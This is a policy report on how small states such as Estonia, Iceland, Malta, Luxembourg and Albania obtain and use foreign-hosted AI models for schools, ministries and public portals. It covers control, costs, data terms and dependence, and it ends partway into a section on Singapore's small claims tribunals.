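# Small states' use of foreign-hosted AI models for official information

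## What does it mean to rely on a foreign-hosted model?

Ministries, courts and schools in small countries increasingly use language models to draft documents, translate forms, prepare lessons and answer the public. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text that responds to the text it receives by generating an answer piece by piece. Companies in the United States and China make most of the strongest models, so a public body in Estonia or New Zealand that wants a good one will usually look abroad. A model is foreign-hosted if it runs on a foreign supplier's service and under that supplier's control, even if the data centre is in the country that uses it.

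In this report, a small state is a country with fewer than ten million people. That limit comes from the Forum of Small States, an informal United Nations group that Singapore founded in 1992. Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2020) counts 108 members, more than half of the UN. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) points out that some members have outgrown the limit since 1992, so membership is only a rough guide to size. Official information is anything a public body tells people or records in its own name, such as guidance, forms, rulings, teaching material and statistics.

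Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of making a model, in which the program processes trillions of tokens of text. (A token is a word or part of a word, and suppliers bill by the token.) Fine-tuning comes later and uses example answers or people's preferences to shape how the model responds. These stages produce the weights, a very long list of learned numbers, and whoever holds the weights can run the model. Some developers let anyone download the weights, which makes the model open-weight. Others keep the weights to themselves and offer an API, a connection through which a customer's software sends text to the model and receives the answer.

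### A question put to a government portal

New Zealand's GovGPT is an unusually well-documented example. Callaghan Innovation, a government innovation agency, ran this trial assistant for small-business owners in late 2024. The agency released the plans, Atkinson's *GovGPT Lightweight Solution Design* (2024), under the Official Information Act.

Suppose a café owner asks Callaghan Innovation's assistant what she must do before she hires her first employee. She chooses the wording, but the agency has already decided which topics the assistant covers, whether she has to log in, and whether anyone keeps a copy of her question. She doesn't have to log in. The agency also chose not to store questions, and accepted that this would make the tool harder to improve.

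Before the model receives the café owner's question, software searches a store of official pages for passages that seem to match and attaches the best ones. This step is called retrieval. The GovGPT team had already copied the pages from government websites, cut them into chunks of 2,048 tokens and indexed them with Microsoft's search service. So the agency picked the sources, with advice from a Māori business network, and Microsoft's software ranked them. Much of the copying was manual, and when the team's scripts failed on a website, they printed the page to PDF. A correction on the original page would have reached the café owner only after somebody copied the page again.

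The software then adds the system prompt, an instruction she does not see that describes the assistant's job and its limits. The agency writes this prompt, which gives it real influence over how well the model performs. Govt.nz's *Lessons unlocked*, the team's own account of a later trial on the government's main website, reports that better instructions raised the models' performance by between 77% and 115%. Anyone who asked for GovGPT's system prompt could read it, which is not normal practice.

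The question, passages and instruction then go together to the supplier's model, in this case OpenAI's GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The agency set "creativity" to 0.02, so that the model would nearly always choose the likeliest next word, and fixed the random seed to keep answers consistent. It left every other setting at OpenAI's default. How the model processes the text depends on its weights, which OpenAI produced.

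Then the answer appears under the agency's logo, with references to its source pages. The agency decides how the answer looks and which warnings go with it, but no official reads it before the café owner does. Atkinson says that GovGPT gives information, not advice, but the café owner may not notice the difference, because to her the answer comes from the government.

The team also instructed GPT-4o to ignore its training and use only the fetched pages. Atkinson was too optimistic in expecting this to keep false statements out, because a model may not follow the instruction and cannot even read the pages without its training. On Govt.nz, where the assistant also drew on a fixed selection of government sites, testers still found made-up links, wrong details and misplaced confidence, and the assistant sometimes used an outdated page when a better one was available. Models have improved a great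 deal since GPT-4o, but governments still build portals this way. *GOV.UK Chat*, a public record of a similar tool in much larger Britain, describes the same arrangement, including the instruction to ignore training.

### Four kinds of control

Several parties influenced the café owner's answer. It helps to ask separately who trained the model, who runs it, who sets its rules of behaviour, and whose law binds the supplier, because each may be a different party.

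The model's developer chose the text it was trained on, probably with little thought for any particular small state. This problem affects even South Korea, which has about fifty million people. GPT-4 described the ownership of the Dokdo islets as disputed between Korea and Japan, which conflicts with the South Korean government's position. Yew and colleagues trace part of the country's push for its own models to that answer.

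The operator of a model need not be the company that trained it. The operator handles the text that goes in and out, and can change the model's version or switch the service off. According to the *GOV.UK Chat privacy notice*, Anthropic trains the model, but it is hosted in Amazon cloud accounts that the British government's digital service controls, and no data goes to Anthropic.

A model's rules of behaviour come partly from training and partly from instructions, and the supplier decides which take precedence. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a chain of command in which OpenAI comes first, then the developer who builds on the model, then the user. A ministry that builds a portal on the model is a developer, so it can change defaults such as tone, format or point of view, but it cannot override the hard rules. OpenAI also concedes that its models do not yet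 fully behave as the Model Spec describes, so a ministry can learn from the document how OpenAI intends the model to behave, but not exactly how it will behave.

The supplier can also rewrite these rules. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, of 29 October 2026, reorganised them around five values. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) compares the old and new texts and finds the chain of command essentially unchanged, with the Model Spec still the only source of top-level rules. It also notes that OpenAI moved a rule about the side effects of a model's actions from the top level to one that users can override. That change may matter little in practice, but a ministry could at most have sent OpenAI a comment about it, as any member of the public can.

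OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon are all American companies, so an American court or agency can give them orders that the New Zealand government cannot lift. New Zealand can still add its own rules for what they do there.

If the supplier opens a data centre inside the country, the text can stay within the border and the data centre itself is subject to local law. But if the supplier operates the data centre, it still runs the model. The model's training and the rules that came with it don't change, and the supplier's home government can still give the supplier orders. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, also distinguish between storing data at home and having authority over it. They write that local storage does not by itself stop foreign firms from accessing or managing the data, and does not reduce a country's dependence on foreign clouds, APIs and pretrained models.

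Singh and Sengupta, who work for the consultancy Accenture but write in a personal capacity, also put the point into a formula. They score a country's control over its models, M, from 0 to 1:

M = 1 − e^(−a·x) + θ·D·C, with a ceiling of 1

Here x is spending on models and a is how much capacity each unit of money buys. D and C are the country's capacities in data and computing, also from 0 to 1, and θ is how strongly those two reinforce each other. Suppose a country has excellent data centres (C = 0.9), has little usable data of its own (D = 0.1) and spends nothing on models. If θ is 0.5, its score is 0.045, which is almost nothing. The numbers are invented, and the formula is an assumption about how these factors combine, which nobody has measured. But it illustrates why computing capacity alone gives a country so little influence over a model.

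Yew and colleagues observe that companies now sell "sovereign" clouds and "sovereign" models, and that this risks letting the sellers define the word. Buyers therefore have another reason to check what the term covers. A domestic data centre can help a government regulate what crosses its border, which is one long-standing sense of sovereignty. It does much less to keep outsiders from interfering in the country's decisions, which is another.

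### Ways to obtain a model

A government has options besides renting a model or building one. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe them for policymakers in *Buy versus Build an LLM*, drawing partly on their experience with public models in Singapore and Switzerland.

API access is the quickest option. The government needs almost no hardware and pays by the token, but its text has to leave its own networks, and it relies on the supplier for security and availability. In a private deployment, the government pays for a dedicated copy of a supplier's model, which can sometimes run in a government-approved cloud. The model version then does not change unexpectedly. Lu and colleagues expect private deployment to be cheaper than an API under heavy, steady use and more expensive under light use.

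Adapting open weights means downloading a model and training it further. This can include continued pretraining on new text, such as text in the national language, followed by fine-tuning. The government keeps the adapted weights and decides where they run. It usually cannot inspect the original training data, since most models called "open-source" are released with their weights but without the full data. Pretraining from scratch gives a state the most control, including over the training text, but requires the most data, computing, energy and engineers. Switzerland's Apertus is a small state's attempt at this. A domestic model is one that one or more states pretrain under their own control for their own use.

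| Way to obtain a model | Who trained it | Who runs it | Who sets its rules | Whose law reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API access | Foreign supplier | Foreign supplier | Supplier; the ministry within the supplier's limits | The supplier's home state, plus local law |
| Private deployment | Foreign supplier | The ministry, usually on a cloud company's machines | Supplier through training; the ministry through instructions | Home states of supplier and cloud company, plus local law |
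| Adapted open weights | Foreign developer, then the small state | The small state or a host it picks | The small state, on top of what the first training left behind | Local law, the licence, and the host's home state if it is foreign |
| Pretraining from scratch | The small state | The small state or a host it picks | The small state | Local law, and the host's home state if it is foreign |

Governments often combine bought and in-house components. A government can license a company's base model and fine-tune it in a secure setting, or combine a bought model with retrieval from its own files. SkillsFuture Singapore, a public training agency, uses retrieval to analyse 30,000 customer cases a quarter. Lu and colleagues report that the agency works 62.5 times faster this way, without passing citizens' information to the model's supplier. None of these routes removes every foreign input, because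 even a small state that pretrains its own model buys its chips from foreign suppliers.

### Two kinds of dependence

Epistemic dependence means relying on another party for beliefs one cannot check. GovGPT's makers wanted it to answer in several languages. If nobody on such a team reads one of those languages, the team has to trust that the answer matches the official page, and an error can enter the record unnoticed.

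Political dependence means relying on a service that another state or a foreign company can withdraw, alter or inspect. In *The Strategic Use of Artificial Intelligence by Small States*, a 2025 commentary from the Singapore international studies school RSIS, a developer asks, "What if the Western powers decide to turn their models off?" The access ban of June 2026 has since made that possibility less hypothetical.

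A country can depend less on a foreign supplier for access to a model without becoming better at checking the model's output. A ministry that runs a downloaded model on its own machines no longer has to worry that a supplier will cut it off, but it may be no better able to tell whether the model's account of the country's land law is right.

### Why size matters

Large countries buy foreign models too, but relying on them is harder for a small country for several reasons, starting with language. Lu and colleagues note that commercial models often do worse in languages with little text to learn from. A language with few speakers tends to have little text, and it also has fewer people who might spot a mistake and complain.

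Specialists are scarce as well. Singapore asked the Forum's members about their difficulties for the *AI Playbook for Small States* (2024), which IMDA, its media and technology regulator, compiled with Rwanda. Members named a lack of expertise, money and data, and domestic markets too small for economies of scale. These are governments' own unaudited accounts, but they are plausible, and they come from well-run states too. The economy ministry of Estonia, a country well known for its digital government, wrote that small states often lack high-performance computing and cutting-edge research. In Singh and Sengupta's formula, this would appear as a low *a*, because the same money buys less where institutions are thin and suppliers are few.

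The market problem comes mostly from small populations. Pretraining a given model costs the same whether one million or a hundred million people will use it, so the cost per person is far higher in a small country. Suppliers also have less incentive to improve their models for small markets. Correcting a model's errors about Icelandic tax rules, for example, takes skilled work, and Iceland has few potential customers.

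Small states have little bargaining power with foreign model providers. Callaghan Innovation chose Microsoft's platform because it already had a relationship with the company, because Microsoft could provide seed money for the trial, and because the platform made it quick to try different models. The last was a good reason, but a small team with a short deadline can easily end up with the supplier it already has. The Govt.nz team, by contrast, compared seven models from the Claude, Gemini, Llama, Mistral and Jurassic families, none of which came from New Zealand.

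A small state can still have bargaining power. The RSIS commentary describes how Singapore has made itself useful to the big technology companies, with more than 70 data centres, over US$850 million in commitments from Google and a further S$12 billion from Amazon's cloud business by 2028. The theory is that a government has more to lose by coercing a country its own companies depend on. Few small states could copy this approach. Most negotiate alone, and they have little to compare their terms against because governments often keep the details of these contracts confidential, as Lu and colleagues found.

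## What have small states bought for schools and citizens?

Governments announce their AI programmes for schools and the general public, although the contracts are often confidential. Estonia gives pupils an adapted version of ChatGPT. Iceland tried Claude and Gemini with several hundred teachers, and Malta offers a year's subscription to anyone over 13 who finishes a short course. The number of people who could take part in these programmes is much easier to find than the price each government pays per user.

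### Estonia's AI Leap

Estonia, with about 1.36 million people, has the best-documented programme. In *Estonia Announces A Groundbreaking National Initiative* (2025), the Estonian Ministry of Education and Research promised leading AI applications to 20,000 pupils in grades 10 and 11 and 3,000 of their teachers from 1 September 2025. The programme, AI Leap, is named after Tiger Leap, which brought computers and the internet into Estonian schools in the 1990s.

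The ministry was then negotiating with OpenAI and Anthropic, and ended up with OpenAI and Google. It also wanted a European chatbot. Riin Saadjärv, the ministry's head of education technology, says in The Innovator's *Estonia's AI Leap* that the ministry opened talks with the French company Mistral, but Mistral's product could not yet do what it wanted. She adds that Estonia will negotiate with any European supplier whose model meets its criteria.

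According to Apolitical, an online network for public servants, every upper secondary teacher in Estonia had free access to premium versions of ChatGPT and Gemini from August 2025, as scheduled. Pupils' access was delayed until late January 2026 because schools had no legal basis for using AI applications in lessons until an amendment in December 2025.

The AI Leap app for pupils runs on ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's version for schools and universities. When a pupil requests an essay about the Greek gods, the ordinary ChatGPT writes one, but the app first asks what the essay is for and whether the pupil is short of time. Educational psychologists in Estonia wrote 19 criteria for how a good tutor behaves, such as helping pupils to plan and prompting them to catch their own mistakes. The team continuously tests the app against these criteria and adjusts it where it falls short. The app replies only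 in Estonian, except in language lessons.

Thian's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools* describes an in-house team that uses feedback from users to refine the app's system instructions. Ivo Visak, who runs the AI Leap foundation, wants the app to refer pupils in distress to local youth services and the Estonian emergency number, 112, rather than to 911.

Apolitical puts the pilot year's budget at €4 million, split equally between the ministry and private partners such as the telecoms company Telia. That is roughly €160 for each of the 25,000 or so pupils and teachers, and it covers teacher training as well as software. The licence fee is undisclosed. OpenAI promised "cost-effective pricing" when it announced the deal but gave no figure.

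The private half of the budget is harder to account for. *A technorealistic approach to AI literacy in Estonian schools* (Markeviciute, 2026) lists contributions from leading partners at levels of €25,000, €50,000 and over €100,000. The foundation, TI-Hüpe (2026) in Estonian, reports "over €1 million" from more than 30 supporters, but an even split would require €2 million. Some of the rest may have come in another form. According to Ülemiste City, a Tallinn business district whose owner gave €3,700, the state will keep paying its half only while the private sector considers the programme necessary and pays its share. Estonian schools could therefore lose the app because local donors lost interest, even if OpenAI and Google were willing to continue.

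The Innovator reports that OpenAI and Google had to agree not to train their models on pupils' data and to store it in agreed data centres. Thian adds that the data stays in Europe. A new Estonian law also treats a pupil's chats as private correspondence, so teachers cannot read them without the pupil's consent. But the programme's research uses chat logs, and Thian mentions a continuing debate about whether this is ethical.

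Neither the ministry nor OpenAI said in its launch announcement how long the contract lasts or how Estonia could leave it. The University of Tartu has a separate one-year agreement with OpenAI, which runs from 5 December 2025 to 5 December 2026, according to the university's *ChatGPT Education* page.

### How much pupils used the app

By May 2026, 154 of Estonia's 156 upper secondary schools had joined the programme, and 130 had signed up for the pupils' ChatGPT app. TI-Hüpe's figures for that month show how far access is from use:

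| ChatGPT in AI Leap, May 2026 | Pupils | Teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Received an invitation | 19,674 | 5,174 |
| Opened an account | 12,417 | 3,895 |
| Used it that month | 5,705 | 2,113 |

That means 29% of the invited pupils used the app that month. TI-Hüpe reports 45.9% because it divides by the number of accounts opened, but that is still below its target of 60%. The teachers' figures leave out Gemini, but Apolitical reports 3,523 teachers active each week in March, a count that probably includes both products.

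Pupils who answered a survey that spring rated their overall satisfaction with the app at 3.07 out of 5, below the target of 4.2. Only 20% were keen to recommend it, and subtracting the share of detractors gave a recommendation score of −27.5 on a scale from −100 to 100. Some complained that the app asked too many questions, that its preference for Estonian was confusing when they were learning a foreign language, or that ordinary ChatGPT was better.

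Only 182 pupils answered, fewer than 2% of those with accounts, and annoyed pupils may have been more likely to reply. An earlier trial, in ten schools in late 2025, went better. According to the e-Governance Academy, an Estonian organisation that advises on digital government, Visak said afterwards that pupils enjoyed the tool more and trusted it more. But ERR News' *Students may not be interested in using AI developed with state participation* reports that he had also worried publicly about offering this model to pupils who already had a device that answers everything.

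A low rating is weak evidence of whether the app works, because pupils are bound to prefer a tutor who does their homework for them. To find out what pupils learn, the University of Tartu is running a randomised trial with Stanford University and OpenAI that includes more than 9,000 pupils. The researchers combine standardised tests with chat logs and track changes in motivation, persistence and learning strategies. Apolitical expected findings in 2026, while TI-Hüpe's own plan schedules interim results for the 2026/27 school year and final results a year later.

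OpenAI has committed to publishing the findings. Its November 2026 report *Responsible AI in Education* contained no learning results yet, according to Park's *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), a Korean review that checks the report against its sources. In the report, OpenAI warned that account activations, usage and satisfaction are not evidence of learning, and advised governments to arrange independent evaluations that a supplier cannot veto. This is good advice, though in Estonia the supplier is a partner in the main trial.

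The figures on teachers are self-reported. Of 828 Estonian schoolteachers who answered a survey, 794 had used AI at work, and the 723 who estimated the effect thought it saved them 1.8 hours a week on average. OpenAI cites early surveys at Slovak universities in which educators reported saving around five hours. People are poor judges of how they would have spent the time otherwise, so Slovak lecturers may not really save nearly three times as much as Estonian schoolteachers.

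Estonia expanded the programme without waiting for the trial. The plan for 2026/27 adds 38,000 pupils. AI Leap expected 10,000 of them to be new tenth-graders and 28,000 to be in vocational schools. Up to 15,000 basic-school teachers also get tools and training, but their pupils don't get the app yet. *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026), an article in the Estonian teachers' newspaper Õpetajate Leht, mentions critics who find this too hesitant. Visak replies that the foundation knows younger pupils use AI on a massive scale.

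### Iceland's teacher pilot

Iceland started with a smaller pilot, for teachers only, which was to run for six months from October 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic presented it as one of the world's first national AI education pilots. The European Trade Union Committee for Education (ETUCE) objected and published a correction, *Iceland's AI Pilot in Education*. About 300 teachers in primary and lower secondary schools received Google's Gemini, and about 260 in upper secondary and vocational schools received Anthropic's Claude. They could use the tools as much or as little as they liked, provided they filled in a short survey every few weeks.

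Sources differ slightly on how many teachers took part. The Directorate of Education and School Services promises access for "hundreds of teachers" on its *AI Pilot Project* page. In ETUCE's *Preparing Teachers for the Age of AI*, the Icelandic Teachers' Union counts approximately 600 members since November 2025. The two groups in ETUCE's correction add up to 560, or about 7% of the country's primary and secondary teachers. The gap may be due to rounding, or the union may be including counsellors and school leaders, whom the pilot was also meant to support.

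The union had more say than teachers usually get in a software purchase. It dealt directly with the education ministry during the pilot's design, argued for teachers' interests and helped recruit participants. Practising teachers with no previous ties to Anthropic or the directorate led the upper secondary group. Guðjón Hreinn Hauksson, who chairs the upper secondary teachers' association and took part himself, said the teachers often asked about ethics and data privacy. The directorate also lists the Icelandic language and culture among the pilot's topics, which is sensible because neither supplier is Icelandic.

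In 2026 the union reported that participants had become more confident with AI, worked together more across school levels and understood the ethical problems better. It gave no figures, and it has an interest in showing that teacher-led projects succeed. The two products are also hard to compare because teachers of younger pupils had Gemini and teachers of older ones had Claude. If one group was happier, the tool or the age of the children could be the reason.

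ETUCE doesn't give the price or data terms of Iceland's pilot. But the pilot had an end date, and the directorate said in advance that it would evaluate the results before deciding whether to use such tools at all. That made it easy for Iceland to stop, which is simpler to arrange for 600 volunteers than for every upper secondary school in a country.

### Malta's year of free subscriptions

Malta went beyond schools, launching a programme in May 2026 that the Government of Malta's *Malta first in the world* (2026) calls AI for Everyone and OpenAI calls AI for All. Any resident or citizen aged 14 or over can log in with a national electronic identity and take a free online course of about two hours, in Maltese or English. The University of Malta developed the course with the Malta Digital Innovation Authority. Those who finish it receive a year of either ChatGPT Plus or Microsoft 365 Personal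 Copilot. OpenAI says the programme will grow as more residents and citizens abroad complete the course.

Unlike the Estonian app, ChatGPT Plus is an ordinary consumer product. The Maltese government chose the content of the two-hour course, but OpenAI or Microsoft decides how the assistant behaves afterwards. If a resident asks the assistant about Maltese tax rules, the answer might not come from the government's website, even though the government arranged the subscription.

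The price is undisclosed. Emerging Europe's *Sovereign by subscription* tries to estimate it from the list price of ChatGPT Plus, $20 a month, and a population of 574,000:

574,000 × $20 × 12 = $137.8 million a year

Renewing the subscriptions for all of Malta's residents for a second year would cost at most $138 million (Emerging Europe gives "around 130 million"). This upper bound assumes that everyone finishes the course, including small children who aren't allowed to take it, that nobody prefers Copilot, and that a government buying for a whole country gets no discount. If a tenth of residents renewed at the list price, the bill would be $13.8 million. That is still a lot for Malta, whose 2026 budget set aside €100 million for all digitalisation and new technology, from AI to cybersecurity and robotics.

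Emerging Europe also reports that the terms for processing, storing and training on people's prompts have not been published in full. It raises the concern that the identity login links people's use of ChatGPT to a national record. The government describes a less alarming arrangement, in which people use the login for the course and then receive an email with access to their chosen tool. Whether anyone can connect a person's login to their use of the tool depends on what records the authority and the suppliers keep.

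The terms of the three programmes compare as follows:

| | Estonia: AI Leap | Iceland: teacher pilot | Malta: AI for All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | ChatGPT Edu, Gemini | Gemini, Claude | ChatGPT Plus or Microsoft Copilot |
| Who is eligible | About 20,000 pupils and 5,000 teachers in the first year | 560–600 teachers | Residents and citizens aged 14 and over who finish the course |
| Price | €4 million for the whole pilot year; licence fee undisclosed | None given by ETUCE | Undisclosed |
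| Length | Licence term not announced | Six months | One year per person |
| Data terms | No training on pupils' data; storage in Europe | None given by ETUCE | Not published in full, according to Emerging Europe |
| Exit terms | Not announced | Fixed end, then a decision | None announced for the second year |
| Evaluation | Randomised trial, learning results pending | Regular teacher surveys | Course completions can be counted |

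### El Salvador and OpenAI's other customers

El Salvador, a country of about six million people, made the largest promise. In December 2025 its government and Elon Musk's company xAI announced that they would bring the chatbot Grok to more than a million pupils in over 5,000 public schools within two years. That is about fifty times as many as AI Leap invited in its first year. But the target covers only access, and in Estonia fewer than a third of the invited pupils were using the app after four months. Choosing Grok also raises concerns about the political views a chatbot expresses, which are a more sensitive issue in a classroom than in an office.

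OpenAI launched Education for Countries, its standard offer for governments, in January 2026. The first group included Estonia, Slovakia and Trinidad and Tobago, along with larger countries such as Kazakhstan. Slovakia's site on AI in education, ai.iedu.sk, describes a programme for trainee teachers under the partnership. OpenAI also reports that a team at the Slovak education ministry used the company's agents to draft revised professional standards for teachers, cutting months of work to hours. Those standards are official information in the sense used here, and somebody still has to check whether the text suits Slovak schools.

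Singapore joined in May 2026 on different terms. Its education ministry and government technology agency build their own tools, and OpenAI supports some of them, such as those for learning mother-tongue languages. The ministry is also exploring tools from other partners.

Greece, whose population is slightly over the ten-million limit, put its conditions into law. Park, relying on OpenAI's report, describes a May 2026 ministerial decision that makes participation voluntary for schools and requires those taking part to assess privacy risks before they start and appoint an AI coordinator. The decision also bans fully automated grading decisions. A government with little influence over a supplier's contract can still set conditions through its own law, as Estonia did for pupils' chats.

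### Does a free first year create lock-in?

In *Emerging Europe*, Pierre-Carl Langlais, a co-founder of the French AI company Pleias, compares Malta's deal to the way Amazon and Microsoft built up their cloud businesses, "offering a ton of credits and then you're locked". People get used to a product while the state pays for it, and are then more likely to keep it when they have to pay themselves.

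The comparison is only partly convincing. A company that has built its software around one cloud has to rebuild it to leave, whereas a Maltese resident can open an account with another chatbot in a few minutes. Emerging Europe argues that Malta could not easily move its citizens to a competitor without dismantling the programme. But the programme already offers two products after the same course, and the government could presumably add a third. Taking away a benefit that voters have come to expect might be harder.

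Institutions have more to lose by switching than individuals do. Estonia has trained thousands of teachers on particular products and adapted an app to its schools. In a risk assessment that the foundation commissioned and AI Leap summarises on its website, the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics warns that a supplier's price increase could burden the state budget and that an outage could disrupt teaching. The Centre also lists a domestic replacement as a risk, because one built with Estonia's own skills and infrastructure might be worse and less secure than a foreign cloud service.

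Estonian officials answer that the dependence existed before they bought anything. The foundation estimates that between 64% and 90% of pupils were already using AI tools, and OpenAI counted one active ChatGPT account for every four Estonians when the deal was announced. Park cites a spring 2026 survey by the think tank ThinkYoung of 5,000 pupils in ten European countries, including Estonia. It found that 79% had used AI for homework, but only 47% had received guidance on how to do so.

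In the ThinkYoung survey, 36% of pupils without a teacher's guidance had AI do the assignment for them, compared with 18% of those with guidance. Teachers who give guidance may also differ in other ways, so it may not explain the whole gap. Still, this is a good argument for teaching pupils about AI. It is a weaker argument for buying licences, because a school can teach pupils to use a chatbot sensibly without paying its supplier. The best case for the purchase is that an adapted app might teach better than the free one, but the Tartu trial has not yet established this.

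AI Leap's first months also give some reason to doubt that a subsidy changes habits quickly. The state offered pupils a free app, but many ignored it or said they preferred ordinary ChatGPT. Both are OpenAI products, so this hardly matters to the company. This also means that if Estonia ended the contract, its pupils would still rely on OpenAI but would lose the data protections and tutoring behaviour that the government negotiated.

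Markeviciute recommends mixing suppliers, and says the worst case would be a ministry that buys premium licences for a single tool and then gives teachers little further support. Having two suppliers helps if the buyer can tell which is better. Estonia is unusually well prepared to make that comparison. The Estonian Language Institute has begun to compare models on the country's language and culture, and the psychologists' 19 criteria could in principle be used to test any company's tutor. Estonia could use both to assess a replacement before having to rely on it.

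The choice in Malta is narrower than it looks, because Microsoft has built much of Copilot on OpenAI's models. In all three countries every supplier is American, so a second supplier protects a school from one company's price rise or outage, but not from an American government order that covers both.

Malta's first free one-year subscriptions run out in May 2027, so there will be no evidence from Malta before then on whether people will pay to continue. The government did not say at the launch who would pay after the free year. It can renew the subscriptions at public expense, leave residents to pay the $20 a month themselves, or let them return to the free version that was available before the programme.

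## How do ministries and courts use foreign models?

Ministries and courts also use foreign models, but they publish less about this than the organisers of school programmes do. Officials can use a model to inform people, by answering a question or translating a form for example, to draft a text, as Slovakia's education ministry did with its standards for teachers, or to decide something, such as who wins a public contract. In small states, nearly all documented use is for informing and drafting. Albania's government has promised a model that decides, and Estonia's courts already automate some payment orders, but neither is an established case of a foreign language model making binding decisions.

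### Luxembourg's chatbot for civil servants

Luxembourg, which has about 680,000 people, has published more on this than most small states. In June 2025 its prime minister and several other ministers signed a partnership with Mistral, the French company that Estonia had approached about its schools. Mistral would also open offices in Luxembourg, according to the government's *Mistral AI and Luxembourg enter into a strategic partnership* (2025).

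By March 2026 Mistral's software was running on site. In the Luxembourg Government's *Kickoff of the national campaign on artificial intelligence "AI4LUX"* (2026), the prime minister's office promised all civil servants a "sovereign chatbot" within weeks. They would be able to give it sensitive information and build their own agents, assistants set up for particular routine tasks. Luxtoday's *The digitalisation of Luxembourg's public sector is gathering pace* (2026) reports that 14,000 civil servants had access by July. Actual use may be much lower, as it was among Estonia's pupils.

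Luxembourg uses a private deployment. Mistral trained the model, but the state's IT centre, the CTIE, runs it. Patrick Houtsch, who heads the centre, says in RTL Lëtzebuerg's *eGovDay* (2026) that the data never leaves the state, which was one reason for wanting a "sovereign" AI. Few small states could easily copy this, since the CTIE had 650 staff and an annual budget of €192 million in 2024.

Houtsch also wants to automate the sorting of documents that citizens send in and the check that they are complete. Officials now do both, and he thinks AI can do them. Luxembourg's AI charter does not let AI alone make decisions that directly affect citizens. But officials may not think of marking an application as incomplete as a decision, even though the applicant has to wait if the software is wrong and nobody reviews what it rejects.

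Luxembourg's Ministry for Digitalisation, in *Lignes directrices pour l'utilisation responsable de l'intelligence artificielle dans l'Administration centrale*, tells staff which AI services they can use, where each one runs and what data they may enter. Mistral's chatbot, Le Chat, runs at the state IT centre (CTIE) and may receive any kind of data. If an official turns on web search, part of the service runs in a public cloud, and personal or sensitive data is no longer allowed. The same limit applies to Microsoft's Copilot, which staff can still use although Luxembourg has added a European supplier.

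The ministry holds each official fully responsible for what they produce with AI and requires a human check. It also tells staff to avoid tools that the administration doesn't provide. These rules can fail, as they did at the foreign ministry in June 2026. *Wenn „ChatGPT“ parlamentarische Fragen beantwortet* (Adami, 2026) examines the foreign minister's written answer to two members of parliament about a plan published by the neighbouring German state of Saarland. The answer's link to the plan led to an error page, and a tracking tag showed that the link came from ChatGPT.

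The foreign ministry told Adami's newspaper, *woxx*, that it had prepared the answer independently and had used AI, among other things, for research. It declined to explain why nobody had checked the link. ChatGPT is not on the digitalisation ministry's list of services. Adami points out that an ordinary web search finds the plan.

A dead link does little harm, but the ministry's staff and a minister missed this one despite a written rule. An outsider could trace it to ChatGPT only because the chatbot had left a tag in the address, and a wrong date or figure would have had no such tag.

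The price of Luxembourg's partnership with Mistral is uncertain. All Eyes On Me's *AI4LUX*, an article on a recruitment site, puts it at €40 million, but the government's March announcement gave no figure. Luxembourg also invested €10 million in Mistral's record funding round in September 2026, according to Tageblatt's *Luxemburg investiert 10 Millionen Euro in Mistral AI* (2026). The investment is probably too small to give Luxembourg much say over how Mistral trains its models, but it gives the government a reason to want Mistral to succeed.

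So far only officials use the chatbot, and they can catch its mistakes before anyone else sees them. The government also plans a legal assistant on Legilux, its legislation website, and chatbots on the most visited government sites. Citizens would then receive answers that no official had read, as the café owner in New Zealand did.

### Albania's virtual minister

Albania, with fewer than three million people, offered a foreign model directly to the public. SeeNews reported at the time that the country's information agency, AKSHI, built a chatbot for the government portal e-Albania through Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service and gave no financial details. A successor named Diella, with a voice and an animated face, followed in January 2025. According to Kris Yotam's wiki, in its copy of the Wikipedia article *Diella (AI system)*, Microsoft supplies OpenAI's models through Azure, and AKSHI designs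 the workflows and scripts that guide Diella's responses.

The Albanian Government reports 972,000 interactions with Diella by September 2025 and 36,000 documents carrying its digital seal. The "about 1 million digital inquiries and documents" in Fortune (2025) probably comes from these two figures. The ratio of one sealed document for every 27 interactions is hard to judge, because an interaction might be a useful answer, a greeting or a third attempt at the same question. Neither figure measures how often Diella's answers were correct.

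In September 2025 Albanian Prime Minister Edi Rama appointed Diella, an AI system, minister of state for artificial intelligence. According to GovInsider's *Using bits and bytes to fight corruption*, he wanted it eventually to handle all government procurement decisions and make tenders "100 per cent legible". Opposition lawmakers banged on their tables until the speaker cut the debate short, and the government's programme passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat parliament. The opposition claimed the government would exploit Diella to hide corruption but, *Fortune* notes, did not explain how.

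People have to write the criteria by which a model compares bids, choose the documents it receives and decide what happens when it makes a mistake. An official could favour a company at any of these points, and the result would look impartial. A losing bidder would need to see the instructions and the model's record of the comparison to challenge the award. Diella might make corruption harder if bidders could see both, but its ministerial title doesn't give them that access.

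A month after Diella's appointment, DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reported that it was still giving the portal's users simple answers. The evidence up to that point therefore shows Diella informing citizens and helping them obtain documents, but not awarding any contracts.

### Monaco's plan for 2027

Monaco, which has fewer than 40,000 people, plans to give every government employee an AI assistant by 2027. Brodie (2026) reports that a European company, which he does not name, will first host the assistant in France. In 2028 the government intends to move it to Monaco's state cloud, connect it to selected databases and allow more sensitive uses. Pascal Rouison, who heads the government's digital delegation, says that people will still approve decisions.

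Rouison would let employees use publicly available AI services to compile and summarise public information, but not enter internal or sensitive information. This restriction protects the government's secrets but does less to keep its documents accurate, because a chatbot can misread a public report and the official may copy the mistake into a briefing. About 1,200 employees have registered for AI awareness sessions, where they could learn to look for such mistakes.

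Small island states have even less choice of supplier, writes Shareef, a former technology minister of the Maldives, in *The real test of AI governance isn't in Brussels*. He says a small state buying a digital identity system may find only two credible vendors, and that the contract is "a rounding error" to a global supplier. Data protection authorities in such states have one to five technical staff. This is one former minister's opinion, and his main example is identity systems, but an office of three people would also struggle to audit a language model.

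### Singapore's small claims tribunals

Singapore's courts have gone further than the ministries above in using a language model to convey official documents to people. The Small Claims Tribunals handle more than 10,000 cases a year, worth up to S$30,000 each. They don't allow lawyers, so the parties have to understand the evidence and argue for themselves.

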